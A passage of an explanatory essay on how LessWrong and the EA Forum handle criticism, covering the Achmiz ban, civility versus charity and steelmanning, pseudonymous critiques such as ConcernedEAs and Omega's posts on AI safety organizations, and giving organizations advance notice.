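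Davis had assumed that the Society owed its success to the experimental method and its refusal to take anyone's word for a fact. Another commenter combined the two explanations, suggesting that the Society's manners may have helped by letting gentlemen check each other's experiments without giving offense. This would support courtesy that makes criticism easier, but not withholding criticism to be courteous.

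One successful society is too little evidence of how much courtesy LessWrong needs. Vaniver conceded that considering more values than his opponents did didn't prove he had weighed them correctly. Davis predicts the opposite about who will stay. He thinks a forum that bans Achmiz will attract people who don't care whether what they say is true, since honest writers want others to check their work. His own behavior fits this. He says one of his essays improved because Achmiz refused to accept an analogy that Davis was fond of. But an author can welcome criticism and still not want a long argument with a particular critic.

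Davis thought author bans were enough, and eight authors had already used them against Achmiz. But Habryka had argued in 2023 that new users couldn't know in advance whom they would want to ban. He had considered attaching a permanent warning to Achmiz's profile, but feared people would see it as cruel. Achmiz proposed a proper ignore function, or separate areas of the site with different standards of rigor. Separate areas would have brought back part of Arnold's archipelago, and newcomers would have known what kind of comments to expect.

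### Since the ban

Many readers welcomed the decision. An early commenter on Habryka's announcement, who had rarely had trouble with Achmiz, still found the ban extremely reasonable and hoped the next one would take less of Habryka's time. Habryka allowed Achmiz to defend himself in one comment thread for two weeks. He then chose not to enforce the ban in software because he trusted Achmiz not to post or vote.

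Habryka was less willing to let the discussion spread. When Sting posted to ask which authors had left, Habryka turned the post into a comment under his announcement because he didn't want a series of new posts reopening the case. The post had 48 karma from 19 votes and could still be reached through a direct link. Davis found no other case in which the team had hidden an established user's personal blog post in this way against the author's wishes. Davis's own critique, about 18,000 words long, stayed up as a separate post and had a positive score, though most commenters disagreed with it.

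Habryka had predicted that little would change for other users, apart from anyone who deliberately took over Achmiz's role. One user had estimated before the ban that losing Achmiz would make LessWrong about 5% less valuable to them. In 2026 the user stood by this estimate and said the site had become less useful over the past year, but didn't know how much of the decline was due to the ban. Neither Habryka nor Davis has compared how often authors received requests for examples before and after the ban, or checked whether the authors who complained have started posting more.

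Davis still writes on LessWrong. He used to publish many essays only there, but now plans to reserve that for essays about the community itself.

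## Rules and ideals of civility, charity and steelmanning

LessWrong's moderators never managed to write a rule that covered Achmiz's way of asking questions. The EA Forum has a written rule about tone that applies to everyone.

### What moderators enforce

Lizka's guide to norms separates the rules that the EA Forum's moderators enforce from softer advice. Under the enforced rules, users must stay civil "at the minimum", avoid sneering and snark, and generally assume good faith. Substantive disagreement is "fine and expected" under these rules. Moderators may delete unnecessary rudeness and warn or ban people for it, and they apply the rules more strictly when the topic is sensitive.

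Later, outside its list of enforced rules, the guide gives more demanding advice, which is to approach disagreement with curiosity and answer the strongest plausible interpretation of what someone wrote. Attacking a weak reading of a comment therefore goes against the guide's advice but doesn't break a rule, as mocking the comment's author would. The guide also says that nobody has to respond to every comment, which is close to the opposite of Achmiz's view.

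Moderators often step in before anyone's conduct warrants a warning. In a comment included in the EA Forum's list of moderator comments, Toby Tremlett reminded people discussing low birth rates to be respectful, read each other charitably, avoid personal attacks, and not assume other people's values or backgrounds. JP Addison intervened in another thread after users began questioning each other's motives. He didn't rule out that motives could be relevant, but he thought that raising them immediately made the discussion personal, and he suggested returning to the arguments. He made clear that he wasn't warning anyone.

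LessWrong considered adopting a list of rules in April 2023, after several users asked for one. In *Should LW have an official list of norms?*, Ruby acknowledged that with a list, newcomers would know what the site expected and moderators would have a standard to point to. But Ruby thought it "fraught" to declare an official list, and wrote that the site's true norm was to aim at truth with every step. The New User's Guide, which moderators send to new users, describes LessWrong's culture as unusual for a web forum. It also links to *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (2023), a list of ten principles by Rob Bensinger of MIRI.

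These principles are recommended reading, not rules. Moderators still judge tone in newcomers' first posts and, as the Achmiz ban showed, in established users' comments. LessWrong probably tolerates more bluntness than the EA Forum, but its users have less warning of where the limit is.

### Four ways to answer one critic

People on both forums recommend civility, charity and steelmanning, sometimes as if they were the same thing. Some prefer a fourth ideal, passing an Ideological Turing Test (ITT), which means stating an opposing view so well that its holders accept the statement as their own. The economist Bryan Caplan named it after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human.

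Suppose an author argues that AI may escape human control within ten years and cites warnings from the heads of AI companies. A commenter objects that these executives would say so anyway, because it makes their products sound powerful. The author could follow any of the four ideals in replying.

| Ideal | What it asks for | What the author might do |
|---|---|---|
| Civility | Respect for the person, whatever the argument is worth | Disagree without suggesting that the commenter is ignorant |
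| Charity | The most reasonable reading, and an assumption of good faith | Take the commenter to mean that self-interest makes the warnings less reliable, not that every executive is lying |
| Passing an ITT | A statement of the view that the commenter accepts | Ask, "You think they would say this whether or not it was true, so it tells us nothing. Is that right?" |
| Steelmanning | The strongest opposing argument, whoever holds it | Answer the argument that forecasts like this have a poor record, so nobody should be confident about ten years |

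An author can be civil and still misunderstand the comment, or can pass the Ideological Turing Test (ITT) and then be rude. The steelman may well be a better argument than the original, but it leaves out the companies. If the author answers the steelman at length, the exchange will look generous to readers, but nobody will have addressed the claim that the cited warnings are worthless as evidence.

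People usually find an argument strong when it fits assumptions they already hold. On an AI safety forum, an objection about money or power can therefore easily turn, when steelmanned, into one about forecasting, which the regulars enjoy discussing. Karnofsky made a similar complaint about how people steelmanned his own arguments. Bensinger quotes him as saying that the steelmanned versions "rarely resemble my actual views". Yudkowsky allowed an exception for people who offer a steelman openly, to show their own assumptions, and who accept the other person's word that the original argument matters.

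### Bensinger and Davis on charity

In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), Bensinger objects to charity because the word covers both being friendly and having accurate beliefs about other people. What someone believes is a factual question, and a generous answer can be false. He would rather people guard against their bias toward thinking badly of opponents, and treat kindness as a separate goal. He also thinks it is too easy to accuse someone of being uncharitable. If a criticism makes someone's view sound absurd, they can say the critic must have misread it, without explaining what they meant.

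A commenter under Bensinger's post had not seen the word "charity" cause any harm and asked for examples. Another had heard of a debate website whose moderators took the principle of charity to mean that people are basically good. As the commenter understood it, the site's rules banned cynical arguments, including some about corruption. The commenter couldn't remember the site's name, so this is weak evidence, but a rule of charity could plausibly have that result. Someone else imagined telling a listener that it was raining, and the listener searching so hard for a deeper meaning that he missed the plain one.

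A comment on *In favor of steelmanning* (2023) partly defends charity. The commenter, who teaches undergraduates to be charitable, had almost never stopped in a conversation to choose between steelmanning and passing an ITT. The commenter sees those two as acts and charity as a virtue, just as telling the truth is an act and honesty is a virtue. This answers some of Bensinger's complaint about vagueness, since virtues rarely come with exact instructions. It also makes charity harder to enforce than a rule against insults, because moderators can only guess at someone's disposition.

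Davis reversed Bensinger's ranking in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). He usually wants to know whether a claim is true, not exactly what the other person believes. He couldn't pass an ITT for Islam or extrasensory perception and doesn't think he needs to. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass one first, because fewer would then tell him about his mistakes. He compares steelmanning to programming, where people routinely accept a colleague's suggestion after correcting it. If someone sends him a flawed criticism, he wants to repair it in case the repaired version reveals a real problem.

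Davis concedes that people sometimes make an argument worse while believing they have improved it, and that an ITT is a good remedy when this happens. One commenter on his post suggested that steelmanning works best on positions, while ITTs are more useful for persuading or cooperating with particular people. This distinction settles most of the disagreement. In the example, the steelman helps readers decide whether to believe a ten-year forecast, but only the ITT shows whether the author has understood the critic.

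Another commenter, replying to Bensinger, gave a special reason to steelman people who dismiss AI risk. People who find the first arguments convincing are more likely to keep reading, so those who know the arguments best may be mostly believers. A skeptic's objection can seem naive because the skeptic hasn't read the standard replies, yet still contain a useful insight. The commenter wondered whether it would be better to pay reasonable skeptics to study the arguments in depth. That would cost more, but believers would no longer decide which parts of the skeptics' case were worth keeping.

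### Can anyone write down good discussion?

Sabien tried to write down the norms of good discussion in *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* (2023). He listed 13 people he considered unusually good communicators, including Yudkowsky, Salamon, Habryka and Bensinger, and looked for what they did more often than others. His guidelines ask people to separate what they observed from what they inferred, say how confident they are, let others take back a clumsy first attempt, and be especially careful when describing someone else's thoughts or motives.

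Breaking a guideline isn't always wrong, but Sabien thinks people should have a specific reason for doing it and be willing to explain it. He expects good discussion to take effort. He thinks "correct, thank you" is often a fitting reply to someone who complains that they would never say anything under such demands.

He also tells people to behave as if the other person were seeking the truth, until evidence against this accumulates. He doesn't claim that everyone is seeking it, but he thinks honest misunderstandings greatly outnumber cases of bad faith, and that answering rudeness with rudeness often makes a bad situation worse. He advises giving people about two extra chances, because someone acting in bad faith will usually show it soon.

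Sabien's method can show how a group of admired writers, most of them prominent in the rationalist community, express themselves, but not that their style helps them reach true conclusions or that an outsider with a different style reasons less well.

Davis's *“Rationalist Discourse” Is Like “Physicist Motors”* (2023) criticizes the idea of listing norms for rationalist discourse. All motors obey the laws of physics, so it would be odd to speak of "physicist motors" as a distinct type. Davis argues that the laws of probability likewise apply to all discussions, and that different kinds of discussion can make good use of them. In a courtroom, for example, two biased sides expose each other's mistakes. He fears that a more collaborative discussion will let through errors that an opponent would have caught.

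Davis particularly criticized Bensinger's principle of goodwill, which favors forgiveness over punishment and civility over incivility unless someone has set up a rougher space. He accepted that this would make conversations more pleasant. But while he could see how a discussion goes wrong when people win with tricks that work equally well for false claims, he couldn't see why harshness should make it more likely to reach the wrong answer. He also disliked Bensinger's suggestion that people argue as if they were on the same side as their opponents, noting that people elsewhere on the internet call this concern trolling and resent it.

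The first reply was that engineers can measure a motor's performance, whereas discussion has far more dimensions. A designer of electric motors answered that deciding what to optimize is a large part of that job too. Nobody could name a measure of good discussion that nearly everyone would accept. Without one, neither Sabien nor Davis can show who is right about whether his guidelines work better than rougher arguments.

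In *Assume Bad Faith* (2023), Davis criticizes the assumption of good faith. He defines bad faith as having real reasons that differ from one's stated ones, and he thinks this is extremely common. If two friends disagree about whether a concert is on Thursday or Friday, and one has just read the date on the website, they agree at once. When a disagreement lasts, he suspects that at least one side wants something besides the right answer. He recommends sticking to the arguments by default and, if that fails, naming the specific motive one suspects, because a general charge of bad faith gives the accused nothing to answer.

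A commenter thought Davis had missed the purpose of the norm of assuming good faith. People in conflict tend to trust each other less and less and to exaggerate each other's mistakes, and the norm slows this down. They can keep in mind that they may have misread someone without believing that everyone is honest. In practice, Davis's default is close to what Addison asked for on the EA Forum, although Davis reached it by assuming the worst.

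### Do rules of tone burden some critics more?

A rule to assume good faith restricts some critics much more than others. Someone who thinks an AI forecast is wrong can quote it and point to the error without mentioning anyone's character. But a critic who thinks a company published the forecast to attract investors is making a claim about motives, which comes close to breaking the rule as soon as it is stated, and the company probably holds most of the evidence. The EA Forum asks for good faith only "in general", which leaves some room for such criticism, but cautious critics may still keep it to themselves.

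Davis, who favors blunter norms, argued in *Lack of Social Grace Is an Epistemic Virtue* (2023) that politeness largely consists of hiding information. He cited the physicist Niels Bohr, who sought out the young Richard Feynman at Los Alamos because Feynman was the only person there willing to tell him that an idea was crazy. But Bohr had asked for blunt criticism, whereas forum authors usually haven't and receive it in public.

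The LessWrong user Screwtape replied in *Lack of Social Grace Is a Lack of Skill* (2025) that people can often be more graceful without being less honest. He recalled asking a girl why she cared about "something boring like horses". A commenter said that asking what she found interesting about horses would also have been better reasoning, since her enthusiasm was evidence that they could be interesting.

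Screwtape agreed that learning this skill takes time and effort, as learning Chinese does. This supports the complaint about unequal burdens, because people who grew up with the forum's manners already have the skill. A British commenter added that foreigners often miss polite understatement, since "It's not ideal" can describe anything from a minor annoyance to a catastrophe. Another commenter feared that people who learn to notice every small change in their social standing will become less willing to risk it by being honest.

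On the EA Forum, a critic who thinks effective altruism is harmful and should stop can be civil but can't sincerely be collaborative. Steelmanning is also likely to serve this critic badly, because a sympathetic reader may turn "you should stop" into "you should do this more carefully". When moderator Will Aldred announced a user's ban for flamebait and trolling, he noted that most of the user's writing had opposed what the user saw as groupthink. He felt "a twinge" of worry about creating an echo chamber, but thought trolls would overrun the forum if nobody acted.

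Defenders of civility reply that rudeness silences more critics than rules do. Based on his interviews, Habryka believed that bad commenters silence more critics than author bans do. A commenter on Davis's essay about social grace wrote that many rationalists already lack basic kindness and that this is often deeply painful to be around. A commenter on Bensinger's post argued that uncomfortable people don't reveal what they really believe, even to themselves. Bluntness may also irritate readers and make them less willing to accept the criticism. These are all personal observations, and nobody in these discussions counted the critics who left because of rudeness or because of the rules.

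Civility rules may also help dissenters because their comments can draw more replies. Suppose one reply in ten is rude, regardless of which side it comes from. A lone skeptic who gets ten replies per comment can expect one insult each time, while a regular who gets two can expect one every five comments. A ban on sneering then protects the skeptic most, provided moderators also enforce it against popular users. However, outside critics are often new, and Addison has said that the team is less patient with unproven users.

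The case for enforcing civility is much stronger than the case for enforcing charity. A critic can leave out a sneer without losing any of the objection, but can't allege misconduct while assuming good motives.

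## Anonymous and pseudonymous criticism

Someone who wants to accuse an AI safety organization of misconduct may work there or depend on the same funder. Both forums let them write under a pseudonym but restrict what anyone can do with a second account.

### The rules on names and accounts

The EA Forum lets one person have several accounts. Its moderators encourage real names, which they think help people bond, and ask users not to create throwaway accounts routinely. Users can't impersonate anyone else, and they can't use a second account as a sockpuppet, meaning to vote twice or repeat an opinion. The moderators suspended one user for six months because they believed the user had double-voted more than 200 times, and banned another for 20 years for returning under a second account.

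LessWrong's restrictions on second accounts are similar, and they are among the "hard" rules in the *LessWrong FAQ*.

A pseudonym hides a writer from other users better than from moderators. The EA Forum's moderators can see the IP address behind a comment, which may link two accounts. They promise to look only when they suspect sockpuppets, mass downvoting or ban evasion, or have severe safety concerns. They never share IP addresses, but they may explain a ban publicly even if that helps readers identify the user.

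Users may not reveal a pseudonymous person's real name (doxing). The EA Forum's ban also covers people who are anonymous elsewhere on the internet. In *Pseudonymity and Accusations* (2023), Jeff Kaufman, a member of both communities, reported that he couldn't find a written rule on LessWrong, but its moderators had just banned a user for a week for attempted doxing. They had also deleted every comment that gave the real names of "Alice" and "Chloe", two former employees of the effective altruism organization Nonlinear who had accused it of mistreating them.

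### Personal information and unsupported accusations

Critics may also want to publish private facts about the people they criticize. The moderators explained how they handle this in the EA Forum's *An update to our policies on revealing personal information on the Forum*. They consider how sensitive the information is, how relevant it is to an important discussion in effective altruism, and how public it already is. Lizka, then a moderator, illustrated the test partly with imaginary facts about herself:

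| Information | Likely response |
|---|---|
| Someone's home address, or a relative's email address with a call to send angry letters | Remove it at once and probably ban the poster |
| Lizka's past ties to a cigarette company, now that she is featuring posts that defend cigarettes | Leave it up |
| The same ties, visible on her public LinkedIn page but of unclear relevance | Probably leave it up |
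| A guess, from their comments, that two people are dating | Probably remove it, unless there is good reason to suspect a relevant conflict of interest |

The moderators can also encode a name with rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. Search engines won't find the name, but readers can decode it. The moderators chose not to remove all private information because users sometimes need it to discuss conflicts of interest or a leader's fitness for a job. They probably won't remove anything unless someone asks.

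They are stricter about rumors that may be inaccurate and could seriously harm someone's reputation, and they advise users to check rumors before repeating them. One commenter disagreed, arguing that many true stories of wrongdoing can't be verified. This commenter thought effective altruists would have benefited from more rumors about sexual harassment and about FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to the movement until then.

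The moderators later settled on a milder response to anonymous accusations. When one came without evidence or corroboration, they would reply with a reminder that anyone could have written it and that readers should be skeptical. The accusation would stay up, so another witness could still come forward. The announcement didn't mention unsupported accusations by users who gave their names.

### Why critics hide their names

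In January 2023, about ten people published a long critique of effective altruism, *Doing EA Better*, through a group account called ConcernedEAs. Most of them worked on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They explained their anonymity in a section they later republished in *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*. They said people in their field depended on a few funders, above all Open Philanthropy, and that the leading grantmakers and researchers knew each other well. They thought that if an applicant admitted to heretical views, word would spread, and the applicant might never get a grant from anyone in the movement. They believed funders who said they welcomed disagreement were sincere, but didn't think an applicant could rely on this.

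Their main example was *Democratising Risk*, a paper by Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp that criticized some of the movement's ideas about existential risk. According to ConcernedEAs, Cremer and Kemp lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over the paper, and several senior figures tried to prevent its publication, mostly for fear of offending funders.

A commenter on *Doing EA Better* said he had seen no evidence that Cremer and Kemp were treated this way, and he gave two counterexamples. Leopold Aschenbrenner criticized the movement's views on economic growth when he was very young and was richly rewarded for it. A recent post challenging the movement's research on AI timelines received a lot of support, although the commenter had never heard of its authors. He also objected that ConcernedEAs had cited their own pseudonymous post as evidence that people had to publish under pseudonyms.

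The counterexamples show that some criticism is safe, but ConcernedEAs never denied this. They distinguished "shallow" critiques, such as a proposal to rate a charity program 12% higher, from "deep" ones that attack the movement's basic assumptions or its powerful members. The argument about AI timelines called for more than a small adjustment, but accepting it didn't require anyone to give up control of money.

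More testimony came the next month in *Why People Use Burner Accounts*. A burner account is one that someone uses for a single purpose and then abandons. The author had used one in early 2021 after becoming unhappy with the community, and said they feared being blacklisted. They wanted to ask Open Philanthropy about its grants, but they worked for an organization it funded and didn't want to look like a troublemaker.

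Sarah Levin replied by asking whether the author still wanted to belong to this inner circle. She wrote that if the author thought it deeply unethical, it was wrong to use a burner account to protect a place in it, especially on a forum for "self-declared altruists". This is a fair challenge to someone with other job prospects, but it is harder to accept for a junior employee who would lose a salary while everyone else gained the information.

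These accounts show that some people were afraid, but not how many, since people who criticized a funder under their own names without trouble had less reason to write about it. They also don't show how often funders punish critics. Counting pseudonyms wouldn't measure fear either, because, as one user pointed out, they are normal on many other forums. *The number of burner accounts is too damn high* says that some users of burner accounts were simply cowards, but that if others were responding rationally to a real risk, that was a signal to "fix the environment". Forum users were still linking to this essay in July 2025.

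### How readers received *Doing EA Better*

*Doing EA Better*, which is over 20,000 words long, argues that the movement is too homogeneous and hierarchical, that many of its common beliefs have surprisingly little support, and that some of these beliefs fit its donors' interests suspiciously well. It calls for members to make funding decisions collectively within five years. It also calls for every EA Forum user's vote to count equally within three months, arguing that the karma system encourages groupthink.

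Some readers were sympathetic. A lawyer who felt able to speak openly because he or she had accepted only a free book from the movement agreed with some of the reforms and regretted that the authors had needed to hide their names. Others called the essay a jumble of proposals, some of them contradictory. For example, the authors wanted organizations to hire more outsiders and also to let staff run them democratically, which one critic thought would leave the organizations with no connection to effective altruism.

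The anonymity made part of the argument impossible to settle. The commenter who had mentioned Aschenbrenner believed the authors were really promoting left-wing environmentalism. The authors replied that few of them identified with that label. He asked how many were right-wing, and also doubted that ten people could be experts in everything the essay covered. If the authors had given their names, readers could have looked up their earlier work.

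In *Possible changes to EA, a big upvoted list*, Nathan Young (2023) tried to move the debate towards a decision by inviting users to post reforms as separate comments and vote on them. He thought the movement's leaders would respond better to a short text and a clear signal of what the community wanted. The EA Forum has kept its weighted votes. ConcernedEAs said they would probably stay anonymous until the movement sent "costly signals" that deep public criticism wouldn't damage a person's career, funding or social life.

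### Omega's critiques of AI safety laboratories

Later in 2023, a group called Anonymous Omega began publishing critiques of well-known AI safety organizations on both forums. The first was about Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021, which saw a draft before publication. Omega said Redwood had received just over $21 million, $20 million of it from Open Philanthropy, and considered its research underwhelming for the money. It also said that Redwood had too few senior machine-learning researchers, that some trial periods for new staff had lasted months, and that many employees had burned out.

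The authors suspected that conflicts of interest had contributed to Redwood's generous funding. They reported that two of Redwood's leaders had, or used to have, romantic relationships with an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, that a Redwood board member was married to another grantmaker, and that an Open Philanthropy chief executive sat on Redwood's board. Romantic relationships are normally private, but these had an obvious bearing on the grants. Anyone who hoped for money from Open Philanthropy would also have had reason not to sign the post.

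Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, pointed out in reply that about a third of the money had paid for Constellation, a shared office that Redwood ran for people from several organizations. Omega edited the post to suggest a figure of $14 million for Redwood's own work. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, objected that any ambitious project can look obviously doomed after it fails. He also defended the research ability of Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer, which led some of Omega's authors to revise their opinion of Shlegeris. Redwood told Omega privately that it disagreed with the claim that its leaders didn't prioritize work culture.

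Omega kept a log of corrections, and within a day of publication had removed a complaint about unwanted flirting because the incident hadn't happened at Constellation. A lasting pseudonym has a large advantage over a burner account because the people behind it can answer questions, correct mistakes and gradually earn a reputation. Omega's changes to the critique are much easier to trace than any changes at Redwood. Omega had heard before publication that Redwood was already planning to give staff more warning before dismissing them, so the post may not have caused even that improvement.

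Omega's next critique, of the AI safety company Conjecture, relied more on trust because it discussed the character of the company's leader. One reader believed Omega was acting in good faith but said that, because the authors were anonymous, any AI safety work they had done couldn't give readers a reason to trust their claims where the evidence was ambiguous. Omega replied that such issues were still worth raising, and advised anyone thinking of working with Conjecture to talk to people they trusted.

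The pushback was stressful for the authors. In *Omega's Shortform*, Omega accepted an offer of help from a reader who strongly disagreed with both critiques but wanted more people to scrutinize AI safety organizations, especially after FTX.

Another user replied to the series with *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, which accepts anonymity for whistleblowing and very sensitive subjects but otherwise defends a "right to face one's accuser". Omega had suggested that an organization stop hiring until it had dealt with the criticism, and the author thought anonymous critics could easily abuse such influence. The author wanted Omega to disclose its members' funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest immediately. Omega had criticized Redwood for being too close to its funder, yet readers couldn't check whether Omega's members worked for a competitor. However, a full list of affiliations might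 have identified the members because the field is so small.

### What a name adds to a claim

*The Ethics of Posting*, published under a pseudonym in March 2023, argues that the value of a name depends on the kind of claim. Anyone can check an argument about statistics without knowing who made it. The case it mentions is a solution to an open mathematics problem that appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Mathematicians accepted the proof and credited an anonymous poster. But if someone claims that an organization rejected them for having the wrong friends, nobody can investigate without knowing who applied. Pseudonymous writers therefore tend to leave out the details that would make an accusation checkable, even when they are telling the truth.

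Readers of Omega's work could look up Redwood's papers and grants for themselves, but they had to take Omega's word that more than ten people felt pressure to conform at Constellation. Redwood couldn't respond to particular incidents without knowing who was involved.

Burner accounts add the risk that several accusers are one person. Suppose a reader thinks an accusation is equally likely to be true or false, and that each report is twice as likely to appear if the accusation is true. Three independent reports would raise the odds to 8 to 1, or about 89%. If one person wrote all three, the second and third add no evidence, and the odds are only 2 to 1, or about 67%. *The Ethics of Posting* names two people who had used burner accounts in campaigns against institutions they disliked. Its author guessed that a large share of the recent burner accounts, possibly most, were sockpuppets, but gave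 no count.

The author concluded that nobody should make accusations from a burner account. One commenter replied that such an accusation can be useful even if nobody acts on it alone, because two people who have each seen something odd may realize it was part of a pattern, and their support may persuade a respected person to investigate. The author asked for an example of this working on the forum.

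### Finding someone to vouch for the accuser

Another commenter on *The Ethics of Posting* raised the case of Brent, whom the Bay Area rationalist community expelled after people published anonymous accusations against him in 2018. The essay's author replied that community insiders, including the author, had known who the accusers were, and doubted that the accusations would have worked nearly as well if they hadn't. The case therefore supports the essay's remedy, in which an accuser who won't use a real name or an established pseudonym asks a trusted third party to endorse the claims or act on them. The author knew of many cases in which private reports to such people had led to results, but didn't describe them.

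Ben Pace, a LessWrong moderator, published accusations against Nonlinear's founders by two people, using the pseudonyms Alice and Chloe for them. He named the founders, and some users asked why he could identify the accused when nobody could identify the accusers.

Kaufman considered a hypothetical case in which Avery, writing as "Alex", accuses Pat of abuse, and Pat says that Avery was the abuser. Pat could normally warn people about Avery by name, but under a strict rule against doxing, Pat can't say who "Alex" is. This gives an advantage to whoever speaks first under a pseudonym, so people in private disputes have a reason to go public quickly. But if the accused can name their accusers, real victims will be less willing to come forward.

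Kaufman tentatively suggested letting a trusted person or group with no close ties to either side decide whether the accuser should keep the protection. He was unsure how much evidence they should require, or what they should do if someone promised more evidence later. A forum's moderators would normally be the obvious choice, but he thought LessWrong's moderators were too close to the accusers in the Nonlinear dispute.

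## Giving organizations notice before criticizing them

Omega sent Redwood a draft of its critique before publishing it. Jeff Kaufman argued in *Run Posts By Orgs* (2023) that members of the effective altruism community should usually do this when criticizing one of its organizations. He suggested giving the organization about a week to prepare a reply to post alongside the criticism. The critic wouldn't have to change anything. If the organization asked for edits or started a long private argument, the critic could say that they would publish the post as planned and discuss any objections in the comments. Kaufman would wait a little longer if a key person was away, but not if the organization kept trying to push the date back.

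### A recommendation, not a rule

The EA Forum's moderators recommend advance notice but don't require it. In *Productive criticism* (2023), Lizka Vaintrob called it a "soft norm" and wrote that the moderators would not ban anyone for ignoring it. She suggested giving organizations a week or two and provided template emails, including one for critics who don't plan to revise their drafts. Critics who want to stay anonymous can send the draft from a pseudonymous forum account.

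In April 2025, Toby Tremlett repeated the recommendation on behalf of the moderators. He later changed "norm" to "practice" in parts of his post to make clear that he wasn't creating a new rule. The moderators offered to contact an organization for a critic, or to collect its comments on a draft and publish the two together as a dialogue. They did not expect people to give notice before posting critical comments, because readers would have finished with the original post by the time the organization replied.

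The EA Forum's moderators are firmer about rumors and private facts. They sometimes ask a user to delay a post under the forum's policy on personal information.

Kaufman's proposal covers only organizations within the community. When a commenter asked whether customers should show Amazon their complaints before posting them, he said no. Vaintrob likewise saw no duty to warn McDonald's about a post against serving meat. By the same reasoning, a forum user wouldn't need to send a draft to a large AI company, but would normally need to send one to a small AI safety nonprofit.

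LessWrong's users were less receptive. A commenter noticed that Kaufman's post had 171 karma and five comments on the EA Forum, but 19 karma and 69 comments on LessWrong. The commenter thought EA Forum users were tired of people rushing to condemn others on flimsy evidence.

### Why a late reply costs so much

Kaufman thinks an organization that gets no warning must either drop other work to answer immediately, perhaps over a weekend, or answer later and miss the readers who never come back. Vaintrob added that a reply can take time when different people know different parts of the story or when there is a legal issue.

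Small organizations have the most trouble responding to criticism. A member of a two-person organization recalled that a critic's email had gone to spam, so they first saw the criticism on the forum. Their colleague was on leave, and they could not have replied quickly without stopping work that kept the organization going.

Late replies can leave people misinformed even if everyone reasons well. Suppose a criticism and its reply each get 1,000 readers, but only 600 people read both. If the reply is correct, the other 400 readers of the criticism keep a false impression. Publishing the two together should reduce that number.

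Kaufman's good example was a critique of the Happier Lives Institute (HLI), a charity research group. Its author shared the critique in advance, and HLI published a detailed response alongside it. His bad example was a post asking why Founders Pledge, which advises donors, had paid $1.6 million from its climate fund to a consultancy. Kaufman thought that the post read like an investigation of a corrupt grant and that Founders Pledge was right to answer quickly. One commenter thought it read only like someone had looked for information and failed to find it.

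This commenter wondered why organizations couldn't reply later, and thought that if people formed lasting opinions from one post, the community should work on that problem instead of asking critics to adapt to it. The commenter also asked whether authors should show favorable posts to an organization's biggest critics first. Kaufman liked the idea but didn't know how authors would find those critics, or whether they could trust a large group of strangers with a draft. Kaufman's norm has only critics wait, although a flattering post can mislead readers as badly as a hostile one.

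### What notice costs the critic

Ben Pace, the LessWrong moderator, objected that people with the most serious accusations are often afraid of the organization they want to criticize. He imagined an FTX employee who felt deceived by the managers before the company collapsed. This person would have had good reason to fear retaliation, and might also have been afraid to say so. Pace guessed that a duty to contact the organizations first would have raised by about 40% the chance that two public criticisms of MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality never appeared, or appeared a year late.

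Kaufman then added an exception for critics who feared retaliation or wanted no further contact after a bad experience. Pace thought this helped a lot. Another participant still rejected the norm entirely, because it would make some correct criticism less likely to reach the public. This person believed critics owed their targets honesty and accuracy but no help managing the consequences.

Giving notice can take up a critic's time even when the organization is friendly. Kaufman wrote his post in one sitting and knew from experience that he sometimes wouldn't finish a post if he had to wait a week to publish it. He expected the community to lose a few good posts because of the norm, but thought better replies were worth the loss. Vaintrob considered this loss the strongest argument against having a norm. The norm probably affects casual critics most, since someone who writes one critical post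 a year has less reason to keep working on it than a professional reviewer.

Nobody in these debates had measured the loss, and Pace's 40% was a guess. Researchers could start by counting critical posts before and after the moderators' 2025 recommendation, though many other things affect how much people write. They could also ask users whether they had ever abandoned a post because they didn't want to contact its target.

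A commenter on Vaintrob's guide described another danger, in which an organization promised to keep a draft confidential but then forwarded it to the person its author didn't want to see it. The commenter believed this was an honest mistake by busy people. Another user, apparently describing the same case, said the person criticized used the draft to prepare a hostile public reply, which answered passages the critic had removed before publication.

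The commenter thought organizations should talk to critics much earlier. A new fact may require a lot of rewriting once a critic has spent 30 hours on a polished draft. An early conversation would save that work, though organizations would spend some time on people who had poor objections or never wrote anything.

Exceptions don't fully solve the problem. One user replied to Tremlett that critics look lazy if they say a notice requirement would have stopped them from publishing, and that critics who do give up can't defend themselves because nobody sees their posts. Another expected that even critics who gave notice would have to argue about whether they had given enough, which would distract readers from the criticism. Vaintrob also worried that people might ask insinuating questions to avoid having their posts count as criticism.

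### Arguments, organizations and journalism

In *Arguing without warning*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight recommends sometimes deliberately not giving notice, even to friends, so that people don't come to see notice as an obligation. Careful criticism is already scarce because checking someone else's work brings little reward. Private discussion can also leave readers worse off. If a critic emails an author with a doubt and accepts the answer, other people with the same doubt may never see that answer, and people who would have found the answer unconvincing may never hear about the doubt.

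Dynomight also thinks most people respond badly when someone questions their results. The blogger had repeatedly asked some education researchers for figures missing from their paper and received no reply. Two better-known writers later took up the research and got no response either.

These arguments are strongest for published essays and research, where the critic and the readers can examine the same text. An organization's staff know things about its finances or working conditions that outsiders can't look up, so Vaintrob expects criticism of those subjects to contain more mistakes. Asking the organization privately first may prevent a false accusation.

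A forum user named Jason drew a similar line in *Poll advance notice of critical posts*. His definition covered criticism that could materially damage a reputation if people read it without a response. It excluded ordinary disagreements and replies to something the organization had recently published. One voter initially chose 20% towards treating notice as optional, then switched to 80% towards "almost always done" after reading the definition properly.

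Some cases are still hard to classify. When a critic recalculates a published estimate of a charity's cost-effectiveness, anyone can check the figures, but the charity could lose its funding over them.

Tremlett compared advance notice to the "right of reply" in journalism, which he noted is a constitutional right in Brazil. But a legal right of reply usually lets people answer something already published. Advance notice is closer to reporters' practice of asking for comment before publication. Reporters normally put specific claims to the organization and set a deadline, but usually don't show it the article.

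Sending an organization a full draft lets it respond to the tone and emphasis of a post as well as its facts. It also makes it easier for the organization to identify sources or threaten legal action over particular sentences. A forum critic may have nobody to help resist such pressure, unlike a reporter, who often has an editor and a lawyer. Sending only a list of factual claims would better protect a vulnerable critic and would still catch most factual errors.

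### The Nonlinear investigation

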